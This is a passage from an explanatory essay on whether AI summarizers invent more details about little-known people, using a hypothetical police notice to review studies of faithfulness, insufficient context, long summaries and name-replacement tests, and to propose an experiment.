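| County commissioner | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Marta Ostrell | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The result depends on the 10%, and therefore on whether an unfamiliar name restrains a summarizer the way it restrains a chatbot answering questions. If the model filled in half of the missing details about Ostrell as well, she would come out worst.

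Neither study tested summaries. A user who wants a notice summarized isn't asking what the model knows about anyone, so the refusal mechanism may never activate. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded subjects that fell between known and unknown, and those matter most here.

They did find another component, in a small Gemma chat model, that may be relevant to local news. Its activity tended to differ between right and wrong answers. In ordinary web text, it was most active on statements that something is unknown, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." Police notices contain many such sentences. The component was only moderately good at flagging errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would tell them apart about 73% of the time.

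### What a model expects of a stranger

But a model with no stored information about Ostrell still has plenty about drivers, pickup trucks and small towns. The notice doesn't contradict this general information, so there is no knowledge conflict, and the model can use it to fill gaps in the notice. When Claude said that Michael Batkin plays chess, it had information about what people play but none about Batkin.

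Steen and Markert found that BART's summaries described people as the "first woman" or "first female" in a position 23 times, but as the "first man" only once and the "first male" never. One summary called a Melissa Levin the first female executive of her company. Steen and Markert had assigned the first names themselves, so BART could not have learned this about her. Presumably it had processed many BBC stories about women who were the first to hold some post. The other six systems showed no such pattern, although Steen and Markert also cite research in which summarizers invented people's nationalities.

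The argument that fame is dangerous is therefore strongest for misreadings, where a model replaces something in the source. Recent models seem to do this rarely when they work from a single document and have not already given an answer. The argument is weaker for added details, which were far more common than misreadings in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined. A model can add details to a story about anyone, and if the subject is well known, such as a senator, those details at least have a reasonable chance of being true.

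## The view that thin sources and long summaries matter more than fame

On the third view, most fabrication is caused by the gap between what the source contains and the length requested, whoever the story is about. If an editor asks for a 200-word story about the Dunsett Falls crash, the model has only a 59-word notice with nine facts to work from. Once it has reported them all, it still has about 141 words to write. The gap would be the same if the driver were a senator.

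### How a model fills 200 words

The notice uses about 6.6 words per fact. At that rate, a 200-word story needs about 30 facts, 21 more than the notice contains. A model could stop early, but to reach the requested length it has to pad the story.

The safest way to pad a summary is to repeat facts, as in "The crash, which happened on Tuesday evening, involved a pickup truck and a parked car. Anyone who saw the truck hit the car should come forward, police said." This is dull, but the notice supports all of it.

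General background is riskier. Adding "Parked cars are harder to see after dark, and drivers should slow down near public buildings" gives the summary a detail that the notice doesn't support. The advice is reasonable, and few people would call it a fabrication, but a reader could easily take it as a hint that Ostrell was driving too fast.

A model can also fill the space with invented details: "Ostrell told officers that she had swerved to avoid a dog. The parked car belonged to a librarian, who was working inside at the time." These add another 25 words and make a better story.

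Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the padding consists of invented details, each as long as the average fact in the notice. A careful model might invent nothing.

| Requested length | Words left after the nine facts | Invented details |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 1 | 0 |
| 100 words | 41 | 1 |
| 200 words | 141 | 4 |
| 400 words | 341 | 10 |

The 400-word story has more invented details than real ones, even though the woman and the notice are the same as in the first row.

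Fame still affects what share of the added details is true, so the third view is more plausible as a claim about all added details than as a claim about fabrications.

Even a short summary can require facts the source doesn't give. For example, the editor might want a single sentence on why the truck hit the parked car.

### Asking for something the text doesn't contain

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do when a text has too little information to answer a question. They call a text sufficient for a question if someone could use the information in it to give a plausible and definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

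A source can be sufficient for a question even if the answer it gives is false. The Minneapolis police release stated that nobody had used a weapon, so it was sufficient for the question of whether anyone had. The Dunsett Falls notice is sufficient for a question about the passenger's injury but not for one about the cause of the crash.

Human annotators applied this definition to 115 pairs of questions and texts, many of them difficult because the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer. Joren and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the same pairs. They instructed it to list the smaller questions it had to settle and try to answer them from the text before deciding. It agreed with the annotators 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 87% without it.

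The annotators judged the text sufficient for 63 of the questions and insufficient for 52. Five models then tried to answer all of them:

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient text | Wrong answers, insufficient text | Right answers, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
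| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |

When the text didn't contain the answer, the models answered anyway between 27% and 50% of the time. Every model's error rate rose, but Claude's rose more than tenfold, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash barely increased. With only 52 questions, each one changes a model's rate by about two percentage points, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking.

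On larger sets of questions, the big commercial models answered 35% to 62% correctly even when the text didn't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues think this was mostly because the models had already learned the answers in training. So when a thin text leaves out a fact, the subject's fame can still affect whether the model fills it in correctly.

Models also declined less often when they had some text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without a text and 52% with one. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, an account of the same research, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with an insufficient one. The comparison is probably not quite fair, since the first figure seems to cover all the questions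 and the second only those with insufficient texts. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any related text makes a model more confident.

If so, the notice could weaken any caution that an unfamiliar name produces. A model that would decline to say anything about Marta Ostrell without a source might explain her crash after reading 59 words about it.

These results all concern question answering, and Joren and colleagues list the absence of summarization among their study's limitations. A question can require a fact that the text lacks, but a request for a summary requires only what the text contains, so any readable text is sufficient for a short enough summary of itself. The results apply better to newsroom requests that work like questions, such as a template with a field for the cause of every crash.

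### Short summaries of full articles

If thin sources are the main problem, models should add few unsupported details when the source is full and the summary is short. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for concise summaries of 1,278 CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-3.5 split each summary into statements and checked them against the article. It classed 3% of GPT-4's statements as unsupported, 2% of Llama 3 70B's, and 70% of those by Alpaca 7B, the worst of the 14. Its verdicts matched human ones on 91 of 100 sampled statements, so the difference between 2% and 3% means little.

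Ravichander and colleagues then sorted 100 errors from the ten better models by hand. They classed 83 as misreadings and 17 as added details. A small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of those 17.

In a further sample of 50 errors by OLMo alone, 46% were added details. If that share also held in the first sample, OLMo made about 24 of the 100 errors, and the other nine models made about 76, of which six (8%) were added details. Misreadings were less common than added details in the older systems that Maynez and colleagues studied, but those systems had learned from examples full of added details.

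This finding is some evidence against the view that obscurity causes fabrication. That view is mostly about models adding details that the source lacks, which they rarely did here. If a good model adds almost nothing to a short summary of a full article, the obscurity of the people in it can't change the number of added details by much, at least in absolute terms.

Most of the errors were misreadings, as the view that fame is dangerous predicts, so that view seems to fit the results better. But a model can also misread a text about complete strangers, for example by giving the passenger's injury to Ostrell. Ravichander and colleagues recorded whether an error involved things like the wrong person or the wrong action, but they did not test whether the errors moved the summary towards what the model had stored.

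The researchers looked for the source of OLMo's added details, which was possible because its training data is public. About 30% of the additions concerned time. For each addition that made a checkable claim, they read ten relevant training documents, and they found no support for any of these claims. Ten documents is a small sample, but the additions look more like guesses than details recalled from training data.

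This evidence also weakens the third view. Most of the errors were misreadings in short summaries of full articles, and a shortage of facts can't explain those.

Another of their tests does hint that length matters. They asked the models to simplify Wikipedia passages, which means rewriting them in easier words without necessarily making them much shorter. About half of the 100 errors they examined in the simplified texts involved inserted information, compared with 17% in summaries. GPT-4's overall error rate was 5% in simplified texts and 3% in summaries. If its errors were divided among types like the other models', about 2.5% of its statements in simplified texts were insertions, compared with 0.5% in summaries. But simplifying can also lead a model to add explanations of difficult terms, so length may not be the reason.

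### Errors near the end of long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied where errors occur in a summary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They also tested Llama on scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed and on US government reports. Short summaries were 100 to 200 words, and long ones could be up to 30% of the source's length.

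They split every sentence into small factual claims, and a second model scored how well the source supported each claim, from 0 to 1. Then they cut each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. These are the results for long summaries of the shortest and longest Wikipedia articles:

| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
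| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini got worse towards the end of long summaries, but Mistral mostly didn't. The three models also declined in short summaries, though less steeply. The worst case was Llama on PubMed papers, where the score fell below 0.5 by the end of summaries that ran to 45 sentences.

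Yang and colleagues checked whether the end of any summary is harder to support, perhaps because writers put the main points first. In summaries that people wrote for CNN and Daily Mail articles, faithfulness dipped in the middle and then recovered, while in Llama's summaries it kept falling.

Yang and colleagues think that as a summary grows, most models rely more on what they have already written and less on the source. Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some of the preceding text than to the rest. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much weight as the first or middle one, while Mistral weighted all three about equally. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, but the explanation fits the result of one attempted fix. When Llama summarized an article in pieces and then merged the results,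 the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

Another fix, which gives the source more influence over word choice, raised the scores for each of the first four fifths of the summary but left the last fifth at 0.64. If the model were drawing on stored knowledge at the end of the summary, this method should have helped there too.

These experiments support the idea that long summaries are risky in themselves, but they don't show what happens when a source has too few facts to fill the summary. Even the longest summaries were less than a third as long as their sources, so the models had plenty left to report. A 200-word story based on the Dunsett Falls notice would be more than three times as long as the notice, and Yang and colleagues didn't test any summaries longer than their sources.

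Longer summaries also did not have a higher share of errors overall. On a separate measure, 83.3% of Llama's output was faithful for the shortest articles and 86.8% for the longest, with no clear trend in between, although summaries of the longest articles could be eight times as long. A longer summary would therefore contain more errors mainly because it contains more statements. This still matters for Marta Ostrell, because a single false statement about her drinking would be enough to cause her a problem.

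### How leading models score

The best-known public ranking of summarizers comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. In late 2025, Vectara switched to a harder test with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sports and politics. Its own detector scores each summary, and the ranking shows the share of summaries that fail. Counting whole summaries makes the figures look much worse than those of Ravichander and colleagues, who counted single statements.

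Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest failure rate, 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 failed more than 10% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, failed 13.6%. By May 2026 the ranking covered more than 100 models, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. Newer flagship models have replaced most of those named here, so the figures are a rough guide to the models newsrooms use now.

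Google's FACTS Grounding test has 1,719 requests that a model must answer from a supplied document. Other models judge whether each response addresses the request and whether the document supports it (Google DeepMind, 2024). In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Grok 4 54.7%.

I doubt that knowing more makes a model less faithful in any simple way. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on questions answered from memory but did 5 points worse at sticking to a document, which someone worried about famous subjects might see as a pattern. But GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 from memory and much better with documents.

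Both tests depend on automatic judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, acknowledges that such judges still have trouble identifying hallucinations accurately, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

Neither test resembles turning a police notice into a news story. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, documents in that test run to 32,000 tokens. Vectara's articles range from about 50 words to 24,000, so some are as short as the notice, but its instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length. For the notice that means 11 words, such as "Pickup hits parked car outside Dunsett Falls library; one person hurt." The instructions also let a model decline if the text is insufficient. These rules in effect remove the conditions under which the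 third view predicts mistakes, and the models still made them.

Vectara also found that failures became more common as articles got longer. Thin sources could still be riskier, because a longer article allows a longer summary, which has more chances to fail. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary with five statements fails about 5% of the time and one with 20 fails about 18% of the time. The trend could come from summary length alone, or from the difficulty of reading long documents.

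Vectara sorts its articles by topic and difficulty, and neither ranking gives separate scores for obscure subjects. Some of the articles may well be about people like Ostrell, but the collection is private, so outsiders can't check.

### Why local news can't separate the causes

It might seem simpler to look at what happens in local newsrooms, but thin sources and low-coverage subjects usually arrive together there.

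Suppose models fabricate something in 20% of stories from thin sources and 2% of stories from full ones, regardless of the subject's fame. An editor checks 100 stories about unknown people, 90 of them from thin sources, and 100 about famous people, 20 of them from thin sources. The editor should find about 18 fabrications in the first group and 6 in the second. Obscurity would appear to triple the rate, even though it had no effect.

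Obscurity alone could produce the same totals if the fabrication rate were 18% for unknown people and 6% for famous ones, whatever the source. To tell the two explanations apart, the editor could look at the ten stories that combine an unknown person with a full source. Those ten should contain 0.2 fabrications on average if thin sources are the cause, and 1.8 if obscurity is. With so few stories, finding one fabrication or none would leave the cause uncertain.

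One test of AI tools for journalists compared short and long summaries of the same council meetings. Because the councillors are equally obscure in both, the comparison can show the effect of length, but measuring the effect of obscurity requires an entity replacement test.

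## Does accuracy fall when only the names are unfamiliar?

The three views predict different results when an experimenter swaps the familiar names in a document for invented ones. If obscurity causes errors, a model should make more of them after the swap. If fame causes errors, it should make fewer, because it no longer has stored information that could conflict with the text. If thin sources and long summaries cause errors, the number shouldn't change much.

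Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues ran this test on nine models in 2026 and published it as *MemoReason*. They asked the models questions about documents instead of requesting summaries. All nine did worse with the invented names.

### Real documents with invented names

The documents were 100 short texts on famous subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota. Most were introductions to Wikipedia articles, but one of the nine themes used news reports about attacks on the public. On average, a text had about 2,300 characters and contained about 38 names, dates and numbers.

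Each text came with twelve questions, one for every combination of four tasks and three kinds of answer. The tasks were finding a stated fact, doing arithmetic, working with dates and drawing some other inference. The answer either changed with the names and numbers, stayed the same, or was missing from the text. When it was missing, the correct response was that the model couldn't tell.

Tighidet and colleagues then made ten invented versions of every text. Events had to stay in the same order, and the new numbers had to be consistent. If the original had 14 casualties, 9 of them injured and 5 dead, the new counts of injured and dead also had to add up to the new total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the names, rules and questions. Fifteen people checked its work and had to step in on almost half of the questions and answers.

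In one invented text, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and Tarvien Molquesp forms the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The original is evidently the article on France, where the liberation came in 1944 and Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. When the researchers asked a small OLMo model how many years separated the two invented events, it answered 9 instead of 11.

These are the results for all twelve questions together:

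| Model | Accuracy, real names | Accuracy, invented names | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.28 |
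| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 1.09 |

Claude's accuracy fell from 95.67% with the real names to 92.30% with unfamiliar ones, so its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%. Weaker models' error rates tended to rise by a smaller factor because those models already made many mistakes with the real names.

Most of the loss came from questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. On these questions, every model's accuracy fell, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on the three reasoning tasks and by 1.9 to 9.3 points on finding a stated fact. The drop in finding a stated fact, the task most like summarizing a police notice, was statistically significant for six models, but Claude's 3.1-point drop was not. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, the changes ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models had a significant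 fall.

This result favors the view that obscurity causes errors, but supporters of that view mostly point to details missing from the source. Here the models got facts wrong even though they were in the text. In a summary, that would be a misreading, the kind of error that famous subjects are supposed to cause.

Alternatively, the models may read both versions equally well. A model that misreads a date in a text about France may still answer correctly from memory, but for Velanthor it has only the text. In that case, fame hides some reading mistakes without improving the reading, and it might do the same in a summary about a senator.

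The main test changed names, numbers and dates together. In a smaller test, Tighidet and colleagues changed either only the names or only the numbers and dates, and gave three models the 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. Changing only the names lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which was statistically significant, and by 1.3 and 1.7 points for the other two models, which could be chance. Changing only the numbers and dates lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for Qwen3.5 35B and by less than one point for the two OLMo models. The evidence that unfamiliar names alone cause errors is therefore weaker than the main result suggests, although changing everything together also lowered accuracy less on these questions than on the others.

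Two further checks didn't explain the drop. When GPT-OSS 20B reasoned for longer, the gap was 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 at the lowest effort. For OLMo 3 7B Think, the size of the drop had a correlation of −0.10 with how often a document's names appeared in the training data, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But all 100 subjects were famous, so this correlation is weak evidence about what happens when the names change from famous to unknown.

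### Few wrong answers came straight from memory

If stored knowledge overrides the text, wrong answers should often match that knowledge. For Velanthor, such an answer would be 14 years, the figure for France. Tighidet and colleagues report such answers at a rate of only 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. This isn't a fair test, because little in a text about Velanthor would trigger stored facts about France, so they also kept the famous names and changed only the numbers and dates. In the four models they tested this way, the rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

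These figures probably understate the problem, because they are averages over all the questions and count any question a model never got wrong as zero. In the second test, Claude gave 307 wrong answers to 300 questions, each paired with ten versions of a text. If all the mistakes fell on 60 questions, its reported rate of 2.8% would mean an average of 14% on those 60. But at most about 28% of its wrong answers could have been remembered facts. This counts against the simplest version of the view that fame is dangerous, in which the model ignores the text and writes what it remembers.

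Documents that mixed real and invented names offer a little support for that view. As the share of invented names and numbers rose, accuracy fell to a low point between 50% and 80% replacement, then recovered slightly in six of seven models when all of them were replaced. Claude's accuracy was 91.88% at 80% replacement and 92.30% at 100%. Interference from what the models knew about the remaining familiar names could explain the recovery, but every recovery was smaller than one percentage point and may be noise.

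Local news usually mixes well-known and little-known names too. The notice about Marta Ostrell could easily have mentioned the governor or a national supermarket chain. But its statements about them would have been true, whereas the mixed documents put famous names into false statements.

### Questions that the text doesn't answer

The unanswerable questions in *MemoReason* are its closest equivalent to the gaps in a police notice. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint, though not a statistically significant one, that when models should decline to answer, they are more likely to answer from memory if the document is familiar.

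On the reasoning tasks, neither fame nor obscurity consistently affected whether a model made up a missing fact. With invented names, four models declined to answer more reliably and five less reliably. Three of the differences were significant. OLMo 3 7B Think got worse by 5.5 points, while OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Gemma improved by 4.2 and 2.3 points. The third view predicts this result, which is probably the study's most relevant one for fabrication.

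### How the Dunsett Falls notice differs

These models had to answer questions about specific details, such as the year of a liberation. A summarizer has an easier job in one respect, because it can leave out anything confusing.

The documents also contained several times as many facts as the 59-word notice, and no question required a longer answer than the document could support. The experiment therefore can't show whether unfamiliar names make padding worse.

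The unusual spelling of the invented names may cause some of the errors. A model probably has to copy a name like "Tarvien Molquesp" in several pieces. Real people in small towns mostly have ordinary names, such as Marta, which any model has processed many times even if it has never encountered the particular person. If spelling is part of the problem, accuracy would fall less for real local people. Repeating the test with names from a phone book would show whether it does.

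### Documents that no model has seen

Other researchers have avoided memorized material by using newly invented documents. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid a company whose workers in India invented almost 18,000 documents of about 1,000 words each. The 17 topics include neighborhood stories, incident reports and local health, so the collection looks more like local news than Wikipedia does.

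The researchers tested 18 models on the first 3,591 invented documents and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with Wikipedia articles as sources. They scored recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. GPT-4o's recall was 87% on the trivia and 61% on the invented documents. Command R+ had the largest drop, from 86% to 46%, while Claude 3 Sonnet fell only from 75% to 67%.

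These models are obsolete, and the comparison was unfair even at the time. GPT-4o had a recall of 93% on the trivia without any articles, so it hardly needed them. Its recall on the questions about invented documents was 9% without those documents. The two sets also have different questions, and some answers about the invented documents are whole sentences, which are harder to match word for word. Tighidet and colleagues paired their documents to avoid this problem.

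Some of the "human" documents may be a chatbot's work, too. Twenty-five of them end with notes such as "No conclusion provided as requested."

About a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document, because the question writers saw only an automatic summary of it. Monteiro and colleagues found that models declined these questions more often with the document than without it, whereas Joren and colleagues found the opposite with insufficient texts. A related document therefore doesn't always make models overconfident.

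*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to invent 15 news story lines of ten events each and write 1,800 articles about them. In one example, a blogger named Selvia Renek questions the transparency of a company called Amber Glaze Delights. Models had to choose among seven answers, one of which was that the question couldn't be answered.

Many of the questions were traps. Renek had asked whether a certification program would be robust enough, and one question was what she had said about its cost. Others asked for a detail more specific than anything in the articles. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the seven models in the main test, and for GPT-4 Turbo on a smaller sample:

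| Type of question | Qwen2.5 32B correct | GPT-4 Turbo correct |
|---|---|---|
| Combines two facts, both in the articles | 79% | 88% |
| Combines two facts, with at least one missing | 42% | 25% |
| Contains a false assumption | 39% | 15% |
| Asks for an overly specific detail | 27% | 15% |

These models are also old, but their results are relevant to Ostrell's case. None of them had any stored information about Selvia Renek, yet they answered most of the questions they should have declined. Research on how models recognize names had suggested that an unfamiliar name might reduce guessing, but here it plainly didn't reduce it enough.

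Glockner and colleagues' results show that missing information is enough to cause the guessing. They had no famous people for comparison, so it's unclear whether obscurity made it worse. The multiple-choice format probably also encouraged guessing by offering five plausible wrong answers.

GPT-4 Turbo also took a four-choice version of the test without the articles. It correctly answered 54% of the questions that combined two facts, compared with the 25% expected by chance. It had no information about the people involved, so it could rely only on its sense of how such stories usually go. That sense may have been unusually good here because a closely related model wrote the stories.

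### Summaries of unpublished stories

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested actual summaries. Nine writers supplied 25 short stories that they had never published online and judged three models' summaries of their own work. The prompt asked for about 400 words. The writers rated 44% of GPT-4's summaries as entirely faithful, 30% of Claude 2.1's and 8% of Llama 2 70B's. All three models date from 2023, so these rates are out of date.

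To check that the stories were unfamiliar, Subbiah and colleagues measured their perplexity with a smaller Llama 2 model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step. The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in the model's training data, had a perplexity of 1.3, so the model could almost recite it. The unpublished stories had perplexities between 9.2 and 21.6.

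The correlation between a story's perplexity and the faithfulness of its summaries was 0.00. If unfamiliar text caused errors, the stories with the highest perplexity, meaning the least predictable text, should have had the worst summaries. But all 25 stories in the study were unfamiliar, with no published stories for comparison, and a high perplexity may only mean that the author writes in an unusual style.

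The errors came largely from passages that were hard to interpret. Of 104 faithfulness errors, 62 concerned what a character did or felt. One narrator on a mountain says "The cold settled into me", meaning that he died there, but a summary reported that he decided to stay at the summit. Police notices rarely leave readers to infer a death, so the overall rates would be a poor guide to how models handle such notices.

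Some errors did resemble the assumptions that models make about strangers. In one story, Claude missed the narrator's attraction to a man named Arkady and read the scene more conventionally, an error it could make without knowing anything about a particular person.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether summaries are less faithful when their subjects are little known. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), a pilot study, assumes without testing that models are more likely to hallucinate about paper abstracts outside their stored knowledge.

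Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *TailNLG*. They gave six small open models a few Wikidata facts about a subject and asked for a paragraph. For example, the facts about Paul S. Newman were that he created *Solar*, was born in Manhattan and received an Inkpot Award. Some subjects were famous, such as London, and others were obscure, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. The paragraphs about obscure subjects tended to be less similar in meaning to the reference texts, and the models were almost always less certain when writing them.

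This fits the view that obscurity causes errors, but Draetta and colleagues didn't count fabrications. A rare name makes a sentence harder to predict even if the model copies it perfectly. The paragraphs about famous and obscure subjects also contained different facts, so some may have been harder to write.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on eight tasks that supply a list of claims. Six of the tasks tell the model to use every claim and add nothing, and no model did so perfectly in more than 30% of its outputs on those tasks. One task uses 111 biographies of famous people, and another repeats them with a different famous name, so that Oscar Wilde becomes the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. This swap creates a knowledge conflict, because the claims contradict what the model's training data says about Wilde.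 Using an unfamiliar name instead, such as Marta Ostrell, would bring the task much closer to a test of obscurity.

Cheang and colleagues checked summaries of 600 news articles, half from years that the models' training data covered and half from later years. But they chose articles about politicians whose jobs had changed, so they too tested conflicts between an article and what a model had learned, not unfamiliar names.

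A direct test would vary the names, the source and the summary length separately. An experimenter could collect several hundred reports of ordinary events, such as crashes and zoning disputes, and make two versions of each, one with a famous person's name and one with an ordinary name that belongs to nobody well known. The text shouldn't mention anyone's office, because "Senator Marta Ostrell" would contradict what a model has stored about the Senate. The experimenter would then make a thin copy of each version, cut to about nine facts, and ask for summaries of both the full and thin texts in 30 words and in 400, for eight conditions in total.

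People would then label each unsupported statement as a misreading or an added detail, even if it was true. If obscurity causes fabrication, summaries with unknown names should contain more added details, even when the source and length are the same. If fame causes errors, summaries with famous names should contain more misreadings. If the third view is right, errors should be most common when a thin source is paired with a request for 400 words, whether the name is famous or unknown. The causes could also combine, with unknown names increasing errors only when the requested summary is longer than the source can support.

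The experiment would have to be large because good models make few errors. To tell an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 statements.

That assumes the statements are independent, but errors cluster within a summary. A model that misidentifies the driver in the first sentence may well repeat the mistake in the next three. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements per summary and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same summary. If ρ is 0.1, which is only a guess, the numbers for each condition are:

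| Requested length | Statements per summary | Statements needed | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 5 | about 1,600 | 320 |
| 400 words | 40 | about 5,590 | 140 |

Comparing any two conditions would therefore take about 1,840 summaries and 29,000 checked statements across all eight. Using the same reports with both sets of names, as Tighidet and colleagues did with their documents, should reduce those numbers, because differences between the reports would no longer add noise to the comparison.

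## How knowledge of famous people and places enters summaries about unknown ones

Even if a model has stored nothing about a person, the name carries information. "Marta" suggests a woman, and "Minh Nguyen" suggests a family from Vietnam. A sport, a job or a courtroom in the story can also lead the model to add stored knowledge to the summary.

### Names that suggest a country

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured this with an entity replacement test in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries and replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country. They left the rest of the text unchanged, including the nationality. BART and PEGASUS, both trained on BBC articles, then summarized 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. Ladhak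 and colleagues counted the summaries that gave the nationality of the new name's owner instead of the one in the text.

In one biography, the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard was replaced with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described an athlete from France who had won the French 100-metre title five times, but BART's summary described him as born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. Another text described Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, but BART's summary described Lee as "one of South Korea's best-known writers".

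After "Tsukahara was born in", the name makes "Tokyo" a likely next word, while the article makes a place in France likely. BART sometimes followed the name instead of the article. This is a misreading error, since the article gave the right country. It's also a knowledge conflict, and this kind can occur even when the person is unknown, because the stored knowledge is about Japanese names in general.

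BART made this mistake in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. The highest rate for any pair of countries was 66%, for Vietnamese names in biographies of Japanese people.

To find out why the rates differed so much, Ladhak and colleagues had BART complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" before it had any training in summarization. It gave the right country for 71% of the Asian names and 14% of those from the Americas. Across the 15 countries, this accuracy correlated at about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries. The more strongly a name pointed to one country, the more often BART's summaries wrongly placed the person there. One possible reason is that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each closely tied to a single country, whereas people speak Swahili in several.

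All the inserted names belonged to people with Wikipedia pages, so BART could have learned about the real Tsukahara. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from another list. Here are their results for four countries, with the figures for Wikipedia names averaged from their country-by-country results:

| Country the name suggests | Error rate, names from Wikipedia | Error rate, other names |
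|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 33% | 32% |
| China | 16% | 26% |
| Germany | 12% | 4% |
| France | 18% | 2% |

Ladhak and colleagues concluded that memory of individuals doesn't explain the errors. That seems right for the Vietnamese and Chinese names, since BART made errors about as often or more often when the names came from outside Wikipedia. But the errors almost vanished for French names from outside Wikipedia, so some of the French errors may well have depended on what BART had stored about particular French people. The names from outside Wikipedia could also just look less French.

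The risk for an unknown person therefore depends on their name. If these rates carried over to summaries of the Dunsett Falls crash, a false nationality would be more likely for a driver called Minh Nguyen than for Marta Ostrell, although neither appears in the training data.

### How training changes the error rate

PEGASUS made far fewer of these mistakes than BART, mainly because it copied more. On average, it copied about 8.5 consecutive tokens from the article, compared with two for BART.

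The training method also affected how often BART made these errors. Ladhak and colleagues compared training the whole model with training only an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters, or only the last layer. Both lighter methods reduced the errors. The last-layer version may have made fewer because it copied more than twice as much text as the fully trained one. But the adapter version copied slightly less than the fully trained one and still made about half as many errors.

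Training BART on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or from the New York Times, instead of the BBC, also lowered the rates. The BBC examples contain many unsupported details and probably taught BART to add nationalities, while its earlier training determined which ones it added.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, used the same altered biographies to test a remedy. A summarizer like BART first converts an article into numbers and then writes the summary from those numbers. During training, Gupta and colleagues shifted the numbers slightly in the direction that did the most damage:

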